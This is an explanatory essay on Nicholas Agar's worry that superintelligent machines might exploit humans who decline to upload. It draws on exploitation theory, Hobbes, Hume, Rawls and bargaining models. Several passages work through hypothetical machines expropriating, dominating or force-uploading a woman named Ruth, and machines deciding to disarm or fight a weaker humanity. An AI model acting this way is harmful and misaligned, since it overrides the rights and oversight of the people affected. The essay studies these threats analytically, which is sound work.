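# Would superintelligent machines have reason to exploit humans who decline to upload?

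## What does it mean to decline to upload, and what is the worry?

Uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would copy a person's psychology into a computer, so that electronic circuits ran the person's mind instead of the brain. The result is called an upload. Enthusiasts hope that uploads would think far faster than brains do, escape disease and keep improving as long as computers do. Some people would still refuse to upload, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011) warned in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that superintelligent machines might take advantage of them.

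The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions Agar was attacking, calls people who decline to upload "mostly original substrate humans", or MOSHs. "Biological humans" is a plainer name. The group includes people with implants and other modest enhancements, as long as the brain stays in control. A superintelligent machine is a machine mind far more capable than any human. Engineers might build one from scratch, or an upload might enhance itself to that level.

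### How a mind might move into a computer

Agar counts two processes as uploading. In the first, a fully biological person presses a button and her whole psychology passes into a computer all at once. In the second, chips replace her neurons a few at a time, and she uploads when the circuits become the main vehicle of her psychology and the remaining neurons only support them. Agar allows that this point may be blurry and spread over several operations. A chip that handled only her vision would not be enough to upload her.

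In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes how destructive, gradual and nondestructive uploads might work. In a destructive upload, technicians would slice a frozen brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In a gradual upload, tiny devices might each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it. A nondestructive upload would need a scanner that could record every neuron and synapse without damaging the brain, and Chalmers did not see such technology coming soon.

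The method of uploading matters because a nondestructive upload leaves two people with a claim to the same life. Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, who wakes up as both BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends and that DigiDave has no right to them, even though DigiDave remembers acquiring them. An upload and a biological human could therefore dispute property as soon as the upload exists.

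A superintelligent upload would begin with a human being's memories, loyalties and moral habits, while a superintelligent AI built from scratch need not have any of these. Agar doubts that this difference would last. He suggests that radical enhancement might leave us able to protect our children and our political ideals but remove our desire to do so.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

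Nobody can upload a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, which popular accounts tend to conflate. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal processes that cause them. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It may write convincingly in her voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Uploading, in the sense that interests Agar and Kurzweil, requires emulation.

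To build a brain emulation, researchers must record how the neurons behave in a living brain, map the wiring of the same brain after death, and fit a working model to both. They have not yet recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped in that much detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or some 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Researchers have fully checked 104 of the neurons in it.

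In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of the model steering a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a preprint, posted two weeks later, in which a network based on a worm's wiring also steers a digital fly's body. A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that a model of a fly's brain is producing it. Carboncopies, a group within the field, complained of science by press release in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. In September a new wiring map set off more demonstrations, including one of a fly playing a video game. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies" in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

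Work on humans is at an even earlier stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced on 2 November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scanners will measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the skull and cannot resolve single neurons, so even complete success would produce a simulation rather than an emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, reports that researchers estimate it will take three to eight years to emulate a zebrafish or a fruit fly, and says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

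Built AI will probably arrive before human brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two timetables. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. The author estimates that funding specific to brain emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against hundreds of billions for AI. Even if such an AI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, a human emulation would take at least about a year, because the work would still include slicing, staining and photographing a brain. Running one emulation at ordinary human speed would then require 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. These are one person's rough calculations, done with an AI model's help, but even large errors in them would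 not change which technology arrives first.

Agar pictures people who have been offered uploading and declined. But if a built AI becomes superintelligent before anyone can upload, everyone will still be a biological human, so the people at risk will include those who would gladly have uploaded.

### Why a reasonable person might decline

Agar's case for refusing depends on a dispute about whether computers can think. Kurzweil believes they will, but the philosopher John Searle denied it, using a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. He receives Chinese questions through a slot, looks up which marks to write in response, and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, all without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle argued that a computer likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them.

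Agar treats the dispute as a bet rather than trying to settle it. He models the bet on Pascal's wager about the existence of God and calls it Searle's Wager. If Kurzweil is right, an uploaded person wakes up inside the computer with greater powers, but if Searle is right, nobody wakes up, even though the machine will claim, perhaps sincerely, that somebody has. Agar assumes for simplicity that uploading destroys the brain, which leaves four outcomes, depending on whether the person uploads and who is right.

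| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and it thinks | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thought |
|---|---|---|
| **You decline** | A. You live, with enhancements that leave the brain intact, and miss the greater ones | B. You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid death and replacement |
| **You upload** | C. You live longer, free of disease, with a far greater intellect | D. You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

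Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that Kurzweil is right, which is enough to defend his view in a seminar. You would still think there was about a 20 per cent chance that uploading would kill you, and Agar thinks a 20 per cent chance, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

Whether it is enough depends on how good outcome C would be. Set the value of death at zero, let *L* stand for the value of a long, modestly enhanced biological life (outcomes A and B), let *U* stand for the value of a successful upload's life (C), and let *p* be the probability that Searle is right. Someone who simply maximises expected value should upload if

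(1 − *p*) × *U* > *L*.

With *p* at 0.2, *U* has to be more than 1.25 times *L*. That is a low bar for a life that Kurzweil expects to be millions of times more intelligent, so the 20 per cent alone gives Agar's argument little support. The argument depends mostly on his further claim that C would not look much better than A to the person choosing.

He has several reasons for thinking so. Medicine may well offer very long lives before anyone learns to upload, in which case refusing would not shorten a person's life by much. Extra benefits also matter less to people the more they already have. Most of us, for example, would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the expected payout is the same. A biological human who is healthy, long-lived, good at bridge and quick at languages already has most of what she wants, and few of her desires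 require a vast machine intellect. Having such an intellect might even destroy some of them, such as the desire to look after her family.

The philosopher Neil Levy attacked both halves of this argument in the journal *AI & Society*. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarises the exchange. Levy pointed out that almost everything we do carries some risk of death, so a non-zero risk alone cannot make uploading irrational. He added that people who had already enhanced themselves would judge the benefits from their enhanced position, and might find the next step far more attractive than we do. Agar conceded the first point but answered that the risk is still serious, since well-informed people who have seen the same arguments side with Searle. He added that he is fairly sure of physicalism (the view that everything is physical)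 but would not bet his life on it. He replied to the second point that a mind as large as the one Kurzweil describes might have lost the individuality and values that make its life worth wanting.

Levy's objections seriously weaken the claim that only the irrational would upload. A large enough benefit outweighs a 20 per cent risk, and even Agar grants that somebody dying of an untreatable disease might reasonably take the chance. The objections do much less to weaken the more modest claim that a reasonable person could refuse. Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious, but says he would hesitate before a destructive one because he is unsure whether the upload would be him. A perfect twin of his would be conscious too, and if somebody killed him and spared the twin, he would still be dead.

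### Agar's warning

An obvious way to avoid the risk in the Wager is to make the electronic copy but keep the brain. The copy could still improve without limit. Agar closes his paper by arguing against this option, and the worry about exploitation is part of that argument. Anyone who chose it would help fill the world with minds far stronger than her own, and would then have to live among them.

"Perhaps supremely intelligent machines will see no value in liberal social arrangements", Agar writes, and so take advantage of people who have chosen not to upload. These arrangements are equal basic rights, secure property, the rule of law and the freedom to refuse, which every citizen holds regardless of ability. Agar borrows the thought from the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who ties liberal democracy to a rough equality among citizens. He contrasts it with the more hopeful view of James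 Hughes, a transhumanist who thinks that democracies could secure equal treatment for enhanced and unenhanced people. The warning does not depend on machine consciousness. If Searle is right, biological humans will share the world with what Agar calls quasi-super-intelligent beings, which act as if they were superintelligent but do not think, and Agar is just as pessimistic about those.

Agar also claims, more firmly, that there is "little chance of a stable social compact" between uploads and MOSHs, because the powers of biological humans will stay the same or grow slowly while those of uploads grow at an increasing rate. He allows that Hughes's principles might hold where the gap in powers is moderate and fairly constant.

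The first claim is about what machines would value, and the second is about what happens to an agreement when one side keeps gaining power. Either could be true without the other. A machine that cared nothing for liberal principles might still keep a bargain because breaking it would hurt its own interests, while a machine that sincerely admired those principles today might change so much in ten years that its earlier admiration would not help predict its conduct. The second claim also depends on Kurzweil's assumption, which Agar adopts only conditionally, that machine minds would keep improving at an accelerating pace.

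The first claim does not explain why machines that see no value in liberal arrangements would take advantage of people. Indifference to someone's rights removes one restraint on using her but does not supply a motive. Most of us see no value in the property arrangements of ants. We pave over ants, but we do not exploit them, because they have very little that we want. The argument works only if machines have something to gain from biological humans and find taking advantage of them a better way to get it than fair dealing. Agar does not say in his closing pages what that something would be.

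The failure of a compact would not always lead to exploitation either. The stronger side might instead leave, or take everything at once.

### What would count as exploitation

Agar does not define taking advantage, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Alan Wertheimer argues in *Exploitation* (1996) that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of her, and that this can happen even when she consents to the deal and gains from it. For example, a rescuer who charges a stranded sailor a fortune for a tow exploits him, even though the sailor is better off than if the rescuer had never come. Wertheimer considers a price fair if it is roughly what a competitive market would set. This test may work badly if machines can do a person's job for pennies, because the competitive wage might then be too low to feed her, yet an employer who paid it would still pass the test.

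The economist John Roemer defines exploitation by who owns what, rather than by the terms of a bargain. In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), he asks how a group would fare if it withdrew from the economy with an equal share per head of society's productive property. If its members would do better and everyone else would do worse, he counts the group as exploited by the others. By this standard, biological humans might be exploited because property is unequally distributed, even if every trade were fair. But the size of an equal share depends on the head count, so machines that can copy themselves could shrink each human's equal share as far as they liked.

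In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), Nicholas Vrousalis describes exploitation as a kind of domination for gain, in which one party has power over another's vulnerability and uses it to enrich himself. On this view, the wrong lies in that power, so the exact price matters less than the stronger party's position when setting it. Of the three accounts, this one fits Agar's fear best, because the biological humans he describes are mainly weak.

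In all three, the exploiter gains from the victim by using an advantage that it is unfair to use. As a working definition, then, exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone in order to gain from them. This definition separates exploitation from several other bad things that a superintelligent machine might do.

Suppose Ruth has declined to upload and owns an orchard with rights to the river beside it. A nearby machine wants water to cool its hardware. Ruth has a heart condition, and only the machine makes the drug that controls it. If the machine sells her the drug in exchange for most of her water, on terms she would refuse if she were well, it exploits her. This is true even though she agrees and is better off than she would be without the drug, because the machine is using her illness to get those terms.

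If the machine diverts the river one night and pays Ruth nothing, that is expropriation, the taking of property without consent or fair payment. The machine may have no other use for Ruth, and it would do just as well if she moved away or died. Under neglect, it gains nothing from her. It finds water elsewhere and stops making the drug she needs because so few customers buy it, and her health fails. It dominates her if it pays a fair price for the water and supplies the drug every month but could stop whenever it chose, with no court or rival able to prevent it. Ruth is then subject to its will even if it never harms her, and a kind machine could hold her in that position as easily as a greedy one. If it scans her brain against her will because it is convinced that she would be happier as software, that is forced uploading, which overrides the refusal itself and may not benefit the machine.

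These wrongs can occur together, and one may lead to another, but the distinction matters because they depend on different facts. Exploitation requires Ruth to be alive and have something to offer. Expropriation requires only that she own something. Neglect is most likely when she has nothing the machine wants.

The machine's reasons may also differ in kind. It has a self-interested reason to exploit Ruth if doing so would serve its own goals, such as getting more computing power or finishing a project its builders gave it. ("Self-interested" here means only that the reason comes from the machine's own goals, since the machine may have no experiences and so, strictly, no interests.) A moral reason would come from what the machine ought to do, considering all lives. Perhaps the river would keep a thousand other minds running, and the machine judges that their claims outweigh hers.

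Both self-interested and moral reasons can also count in Ruth's favour. A selfish machine may have reason to trade honestly if a reputation for cheating would harm it, and most moral views forbid robbing the sick. Rights like Ruth's protect people from well-meaning machines as well as from the selfish kind that Agar's phrase about taking advantage suggests. A well-meaning machine that saw no value in those rights might drain her river for the sake of the thousand, which would expropriate her without exploiting her, since the machine would keep none of the water for itself.

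## Does liberal equality depend on people being roughly equal in power?

Ruth's rights give her little protection against a machine that can ignore them and wants to. Fukuyama, from whom Agar takes his worry, thinks liberal societies work because hardly anyone is strong enough to ignore other people's rights. Agar quotes Fukuyama's question about what will happen to political rights once we can breed "some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". The image comes from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote shortly before he died in 1826 that most of mankind had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama fears that technology could make this untrue.

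### Fukuyama's argument

*Citizen Cyborg* (2011), a two-part summary of a chapter in Agar's book *Humanity's End*, lays out Fukuyama's reasoning. It comes to three premises:

1. Liberal rights rest on a belief that all citizens are moral equals.
2. That belief rests on a rough equality of ability. Some people are better than others at particular things, but no group has a decisive advantage.
3. Radical enhancement would give some people a decisive advantage.

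If all three are true, liberal rights will lose their support once radically enhanced people exist. Fukuyama was thinking mainly of genetic engineering. Agar extends the worry to uploads and other superintelligent machines, whose advantage over ordinary people would be much larger.

Fukuyama does not always link equality to ability in the same way. In *Transhumanism* (2004), a magazine essay, he wrote that equal rights depend on believing in a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence. He warned that transhumanists want to modify that essence, and that equality might be the first thing lost. On this version, a person could become far cleverer and remain an equal, provided that the essence survived. If equality instead depends on nobody having a decisive advantage, greater intelligence alone could end it. A superintelligent AI built from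 scratch would fail both tests, since it would lack a human essence and be more powerful than any human. An upload is a harder case because it would start out with a human psychology.

The version about essence is difficult to use because nobody can say exactly what the essence is. Fukuyama calls it Factor X and describes it as a bundle of traits that only humans have. An essay in Reason magazine asked whether people whose genes protected them from suicidal depression would be any less human than Sylvia Plath, and it is hard to see why they would be.

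More recently, Fukuyama has emphasized what people believe. He told Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* that liberalism and democracy both presuppose human equality and will not survive once people accept that there are different categories of human being. In the Middle Ages, he says, poor nutrition left common people shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats, and these visible differences reinforced the belief that the classes should have different political standing. He also mentions the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose makers engineered them to lack some human capabilities, so other people felt free to exploit them.

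### Hobbes, Hart and Hume on the balance of strength

The idea that justice depends on a balance of strength long predates Fukuyama. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are by nature so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He concluded that nobody is safe without an agreement to keep the peace. Because people who think themselves equal will accept peace only on equal terms, he added, we should treat one another as equals even if nature has made us unequal.

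Whether people gain from respecting a boundary can depend on how evenly matched they are. Suppose two neighbours want the same field, which is worth 60 to either of them, and a fight would do 40 worth of damage to each. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 30 − 40 = −10 from fighting. Splitting the field would give each of them 30, so both have a reason to respect a boundary. Now suppose one of them becomes strong enough to win every time and suffer only 1 in damage. She gets 59 by fighting and 30 by sharing, so she no longer gains from respecting the boundary, although her neighbour needs his half as much as before.

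Hobbes held that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, and that if any man had possessed such power, there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone else as he saw fit.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives a milder version in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He lists "approximate equality" among a few plain facts that explain why every legal system restricts violence and protects some form of property. Nobody is so much stronger than other people that he can dominate them for long without help, because even the strongest person has to sleep. Human vulnerability is another of these facts. Hart points out that if people had shells that made them almost immune to attack by one another, as some animals do, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. A superintelligent machine with copies in several data centres would not need to sleep and would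 be harder to kill than any animal with a shell.

David Hume came closest to describing the situation that Agar fears. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a species living among us that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it can never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He says that the laws of humanity would bind us "to give gentle usage to these creatures", but that we would owe them nothing under the rules of justice. Zagorac calls the passage controversial in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*.

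Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks of justice as a set of conventions, mostly about property, that people adopt for their own benefit. *Hume on Resentment* explains that only those who are roughly equal belong to a true society, since only their interests help determine the conventions. The weak species would live alongside that society without being part of it, and its members could keep possessions only as long as the stronger species allowed.

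If Hume is right, Ruth could hope that a humane machine would keep making her heart drug. But if it took her river, she could accuse it only of unkindness, and she might not be able to call it unkind if it uploaded her by force for her own good.

Hume's own examples give some reason to doubt that the weak could rely even on gentleness. He thought our relation to animals plainly fits his description. He also wrote that Europeans were tempted by their superiority over the native peoples of America to imagine themselves in the same position, and then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. They were wrong about their position, since the native peoples could and did resist. But if a mistaken belief in other people's helplessness had that effect, an accurate belief might well have it too.

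### Why contract theories divide

Modern philosophers who explain justice as a kind of agreement disagree about whether creatures like Hume's are owed justice. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), traced the dispute to two ideas of what the agreement is for. In one, justice is a bargain that leaves every party better off. In the other, it is whatever people would accept if they set their bargaining strength aside.

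David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern defence of justice as a bargain. Gauthier asks what limits on their own conduct self-interested people would agree to if each expected to gain from the agreement. Suppose a machine can produce goods worth *V* by itself and *V* + *c* with Ruth's willing help. They then have *c* to divide, and if *c* is zero, they have nothing to bargain about. Hobbes would let Ruth bargain with the threat of the damage, *d*, that she could do by resisting. Gauthier does not let people improve their bargaining position by making others worse off, but he applies this restriction only among those who can expect to benefit from cooperating, so it would not help Ruth if she had nothing to contribute. He accepts that his theory leaves out animals and people with severe disabilities from birth. If *c* and *d* both fell to nearly nothing, it would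 leave out biological humans too.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a different kind of agreement, in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, strength and intelligence. Anyone who might turn out to be the weakest member of society has good reason to insist on equal basic liberties for everyone. A machine that did not know whether it would turn out to be a machine or Ruth would want Ruth's rights to be secure.

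Nobody is really behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A machine that already wants to be fair can use the thought experiment to work out what fairness requires. But a machine that knows its own strength has to choose to ignore that strength, and the thought experiment gives it no selfish reason to do so. Even a willing machine could choose which facts about itself to ignore. The second part of *Citizen Cyborg* observes that Rawls's bargainers forget only some of their traits, so the outcome depends heavily on which ones. If the machines ignored their wealth but not their enhancements, they would probably design a society that was fair to superintelligent machines but not necessarily to humans.

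Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power. Following Hume and Hart, he wrote that questions of justice arise among people whose powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Barry thought this assumption had no place in a theory of impartial justice, and he seems to be right, because if fairness means setting strength aside, a person's weakness cannot be a reason to deny her fair treatment.

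Agar doubts that much stronger beings would set their strength aside, and he compares their likely attitude towards us to our attitude towards working dogs. Dogs guide blind people and sniff out drugs for the police. In return we give them food, shelter and attention, but we do not think this work entitles them to the same standing as people. Posthumans (Agar's word for radically enhanced people, including uploads) might reward us in the same way, in proportion to what we did for them.

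The comparison with guide dogs shows that cooperation need not lead to equality even when both sides benefit, and that someone can be well looked after and still have no liberal rights. A guide dog cannot own a house or turn down an assignment. But humans differ greatly from dogs because we can make promises and object to our terms. Agar grants that humans can argue for better treatment, but replies that posthumans would reason about morality in a far more sophisticated way and might not be persuaded. That is possible, but a clever listener does not make an argument bad, and some of the arguments for respecting people who refuse to upload may be good.

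### Rights for people who cannot resist

Infants are a problem for the view that rights depend on power. A newborn cannot fight, retaliate or bargain, yet liberal states treat killing one as murder and allow a baby to own property through a trustee. They give the same protections to adults with profound disabilities.

A follower of Hobbes can explain some of the protection we give to people with little power. Anyone who harms a baby risks retaliation from its parents. Any adult might become disabled, so every adult has a selfish reason to support laws that protect disabled people. These reasons would give biological humans less protection from machines. Some uploads may have parents or children who declined to upload, but an AI built from scratch would have no relatives to protect, and no machine would need to protect itself against becoming a biological human.

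I doubt these explanations cover everything, though. An orphan with a severe disability has no family to avenge her, and most people who would be horrified by her murder are not thinking about their own insurance. They believe her life matters. A machine could in principle believe the same about Ruth.

But infants and severely disabled people do not have the full set of liberal rights. Fukuyama made this point in his interview with Walker, who had asked him about Neanderthals. We do not let children vote, or let somebody with severe Alzheimer's disease drive or make all of her own decisions. Fukuyama thinks that if a related species never developed beyond the mental age of seven, we should protect its members from pain and from losing their children, but there would be a strong case against giving them all the rights we have. A superintelligent machine might think the same about us, and might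 see Ruth's refusal to upload as something to overrule, the way parents overrule a seven-year-old who refuses medicine. The example of infants therefore supports Ruth's right to life better than her right to refuse to upload.

James Hughes, the transhumanist whose optimism Agar rejects, would protect both by changing what rights are based on. In *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes (2004) argues that our capacity for thought, feeling and conscience is what matters about us. He borrows John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can reason, reflect and recognise itself as the same thing at different times. He would give rights and citizenship to any such being, whether ape, human, posthuman or machine. Under this programme, which he calls democratic transhumanism, posthumans would have a duty to respect ordinary humans' autonomy, much as we now have a duty to respect that of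 disabled people.

If personhood is a threshold, it does not matter how far above it a machine is. Rawls compares this to a circle, where every point inside is equally inside, however near the edge. Ruth would have the same basic rights as a mind a million times more intelligent because she too can reason and make plans for her life. This is a good answer to the idea that greater ability must bring greater rights, although a machine might set the threshold somewhere else. Hughes's definition also excludes newborn babies, the clearest case we have of rights without power, because they cannot reflect on themselves or remember their past. He would need some further reason to protect them.

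### Would law be enough?

Hughes was replying in part to a proposal for a worldwide ban on making posthumans. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty under which countries would outlaw any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically modified embryo. They believe human rights get their meaning from our all belonging to a single species. If genetic engineering produced a second species, they predict, its members would probably view ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might anticipate this and try to kill the posthumans first.

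The prediction of a first strike fits poorly with the idea that ordinary humans would be helpless. If these humans had any real chance of success, the posthumans would have the reason Hobbes describes for making peace with them.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that there is always a risk of one group enslaving another, and that modern societies have laws and institutions to prevent it. These work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. Bostrom also doubts that humanity would split neatly in two. He expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with the range of unenhanced people. The tallest 90 per cent of the population could already band together to kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but they do not. Bostrom takes this as evidence that a well-organised society can survive even when it contains many groups capable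 of destroying the others.

This reply is convincing for moderately enhanced people but less so for superintelligent machines. Tall people have no common purpose and no quarrel with short people, and the police would soon stop any tall people who started killing short ones. The police can stop a strong man because together they are stronger than he is. Law can therefore protect weak citizens from strong ones only while the people and machines enforcing it are able and willing to overpower anyone who breaks it. If machines did most of the policing, Ruth's safety would depend on what those machines wanted.

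Bostrom recognises this limit. He considers a being, or a small group of beings, that could take over the planet, and says that superintelligent machines might raise this concern in a few decades. In that case, where the difference in power is greatest, he too relies on the stronger party's character for protection, rather than on courts or police. He says that anyone who means to create such a being must make sure that it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies, and that a programmer should have to make a strong case that launching it is safer than not doing so.

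### Agar's reply about ideals and conduct

Agar thinks history gives us reason to doubt that posthumans would act on Hughes's principles, even if Hughes is right about rights. Slavery continued long after its intellectual defences had failed, and women still face oppression despite great legal and moral victories. The morality people live by often has little to do with the one philosophers recommend, and bringing the two closer usually takes constant pressure.

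In a review of Agar's book (*Book review*, 2010), Bronstein also finds it unclear how a general belief in common personhood would arise. Chimpanzees still have no political rights, though we have long known how much they resemble us. Even campaigners for animals put humans first when they cannot save both.

Bostrom draws a more hopeful lesson from this history. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who are not white, and he sees no reason why adding posthumans should push anyone else out. These changes were progress, but the people who gained from them were never powerless in Hume's sense. They could strike, riot, fight in wars and embarrass their rulers. Their success is therefore poor evidence about what happens to people who can do none of these things. It is also poor evidence for Agar's view, because it does not show that moral argument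 had no effect.

The strongest answer to Agar is that posthumans might improve their characters along with their intellects, and so keep their principles better than we do. Hughes is not fully sure of this. In a letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), he asks whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to remove all their fellow-feeling for mere humans. He concludes that we would have to make sure our descendants kept the capacity for solidarity, even though this would limit their freedom to redesign themselves. His scheme therefore has to control what posthumans care about as well as what rights humans have.

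Agar argues from precaution that a serious possibility of bad treatment is enough to justify restricting radical enhancement, and that its supporters should have to show that the danger can be avoided. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to allow, but it leaves open how likely bad treatment is. *Citizen Cyborg* mentions that Agar also sees a danger in posthumans who think it right to sacrifice some people for a greater total good. These posthumans would treat people badly because they were acting on an ideal, rather than because they had failed to live up to one.

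### The weakest premise

I think the weakest of Fukuyama's premises is that moral equality rests on rough equality of ability. The claim that radical enhancement would end rough equality is doubtful for modest enhancements, but a superintelligent machine that could safely ignore human resistance would end it by definition. One could also deny that liberal rights rest on a belief in moral equality and say, with Hobbes, that they are only a peace treaty. This would not help biological humans, because the strong would have no reason to keep the treaty once they stopped needing peace.

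The link between moral equality and ability is weak partly because it can mean several things. It is implausible as a claim about what justifies rights, since hardly anyone thinks babies have a weaker right to life because they are physically weaker. It also has a poor historical record as a claim about what people believe. Fukuyama himself points out that women and black people "did not make the cut" when Jefferson, who owned slaves, wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal. Their natural abilities were the same then as they are now. Hart drew the same lesson from slave societies, writing that a society must protect some of its members from one another in order to last, but unfortunately does not have to protect all of them.

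The link is much more plausible as a claim about what makes strong people respect the rights of weak ones. Most of us don't rob our neighbours because we think it would be wrong, we like them, and we would probably go to prison. Someone who became unstoppable would lose only the last of these reasons, and he might behave as before if the others mattered to him. But he would now dominate his neighbours, who would depend entirely on his good will.

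A machine's superior power would remove a selfish reason for treating Ruth as an equal, but it would not give the machine a reason to think of her as less than one. Losing the selfish reason matters most if the machine has no moral reason to treat her as an equal.

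## Can an agreement last when one side keeps growing stronger?

A machine with no moral reason to respect humans might still keep a bargain with them, but Agar doubts that a bargain could last if one side's power grew exponentially. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in trying to explain why states sometimes fight a rising rival when a deal would be better for both. Their theory supports part of Agar's claim and changes the rest.

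### What a threat is worth

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that this makes war puzzling, because two sides that could foresee the likely result could divide things in line with it without fighting.

Suppose machines and biological humans both want a resource worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The machines would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *c*, so they can expect *p* − *c* from a war and have no selfish reason to accept less in a deal. The most that humans can hold by threat alone is therefore

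1 − (*p* − *c*) = 1 − *p* + *c*.

Humans also have a minimum, equal to their chance of winning minus their losses from fighting. Both sides prefer any division between the minimum and the maximum to war. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range.

If the sides are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5) and the machines would lose 0.1 by fighting, humans can hold up to 0.6. They can hold more than half because the machines would give up a little to avoid a war. If the machines are almost sure to win (*p* = 0.99) and would lose only 0.001 by fighting, humans can hold at most 0.011. As *p* approaches 1, the human share falls to *c*, the amount the machines would lose by fighting. A machine like Ruth's neighbour would leave her water worth only as much as it would lose by driving her off the river.

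A tiny share of resources might still be worth having if machines made everything far more productive. In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), humans need only 1/*s* of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, where *s* is how many times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. A share of 0.011 would therefore be enough once productivity had risen about 91-fold. But if the AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, humans can hold such a share only if it is smaller than the damage they could do in a conflict, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce. Damage of a fixed size becomes a smaller fraction as the AI's output grows, so if that output grew a thousandfold, the same threat would protect only a thousandth of the share, and human productivity would have to rise a thousandfold to make up for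 it.

Agar's two conditions for a lasting compact are that the gap in power be moderate and that it be constant. A moderate gap gives humans decent terms, and a constant gap helps those terms last, because a deal that is better than war for both sides this year will still be better next year. If the gap were constant but enormous, the compact could be stable and still leave humans with almost nothing.

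Even if the gap in power stays constant, a state may prefer one costly war to paying for deterrence forever, as Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem*. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the unending cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. If humans could still sabotage data centres, machines would have to guard them, and the ability to do this harm would protect humans only if leaving them alone cost less than disarming them. If guarding cost 0.02 a year and disarming the humans cost 0.1 once, guarding would have cost more in total by the sixth year.

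### A promise the machines cannot make

Now suppose the resource yields 1 every year and the machines are growing stronger. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so next year's yield counts for 0.9 today, the following year's for 0.81, and so on. Holding the resource forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Humans have an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost them 1, once. Next year they will be powerless. Fighting now is worth

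0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

If humans keep the peace, the most the machines can give them this year is the whole yield, which is 1. After that, the machines can take everything. The machines might choose to tax people every year instead, as in a model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), but humans could not hold them to any particular rate. Fighting is worth 4 to humans, so they do better to fight.

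War leaves both sides worse off than an equal split would. If fighting would also reduce the machines' payoff by 1, a war would be worth 4 to each side, while splitting the yield equally every year would be worth 5. The machines would promise an equal split today, but nobody would believe them, because they could break the promise next year without penalty. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later be able to break it and cannot bind itself not to.

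This can happen even if neither side is malicious or mistaken. In Fearon's model, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about who is stronger. The declining side may not expect an attack, but it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans even without invading anyone.

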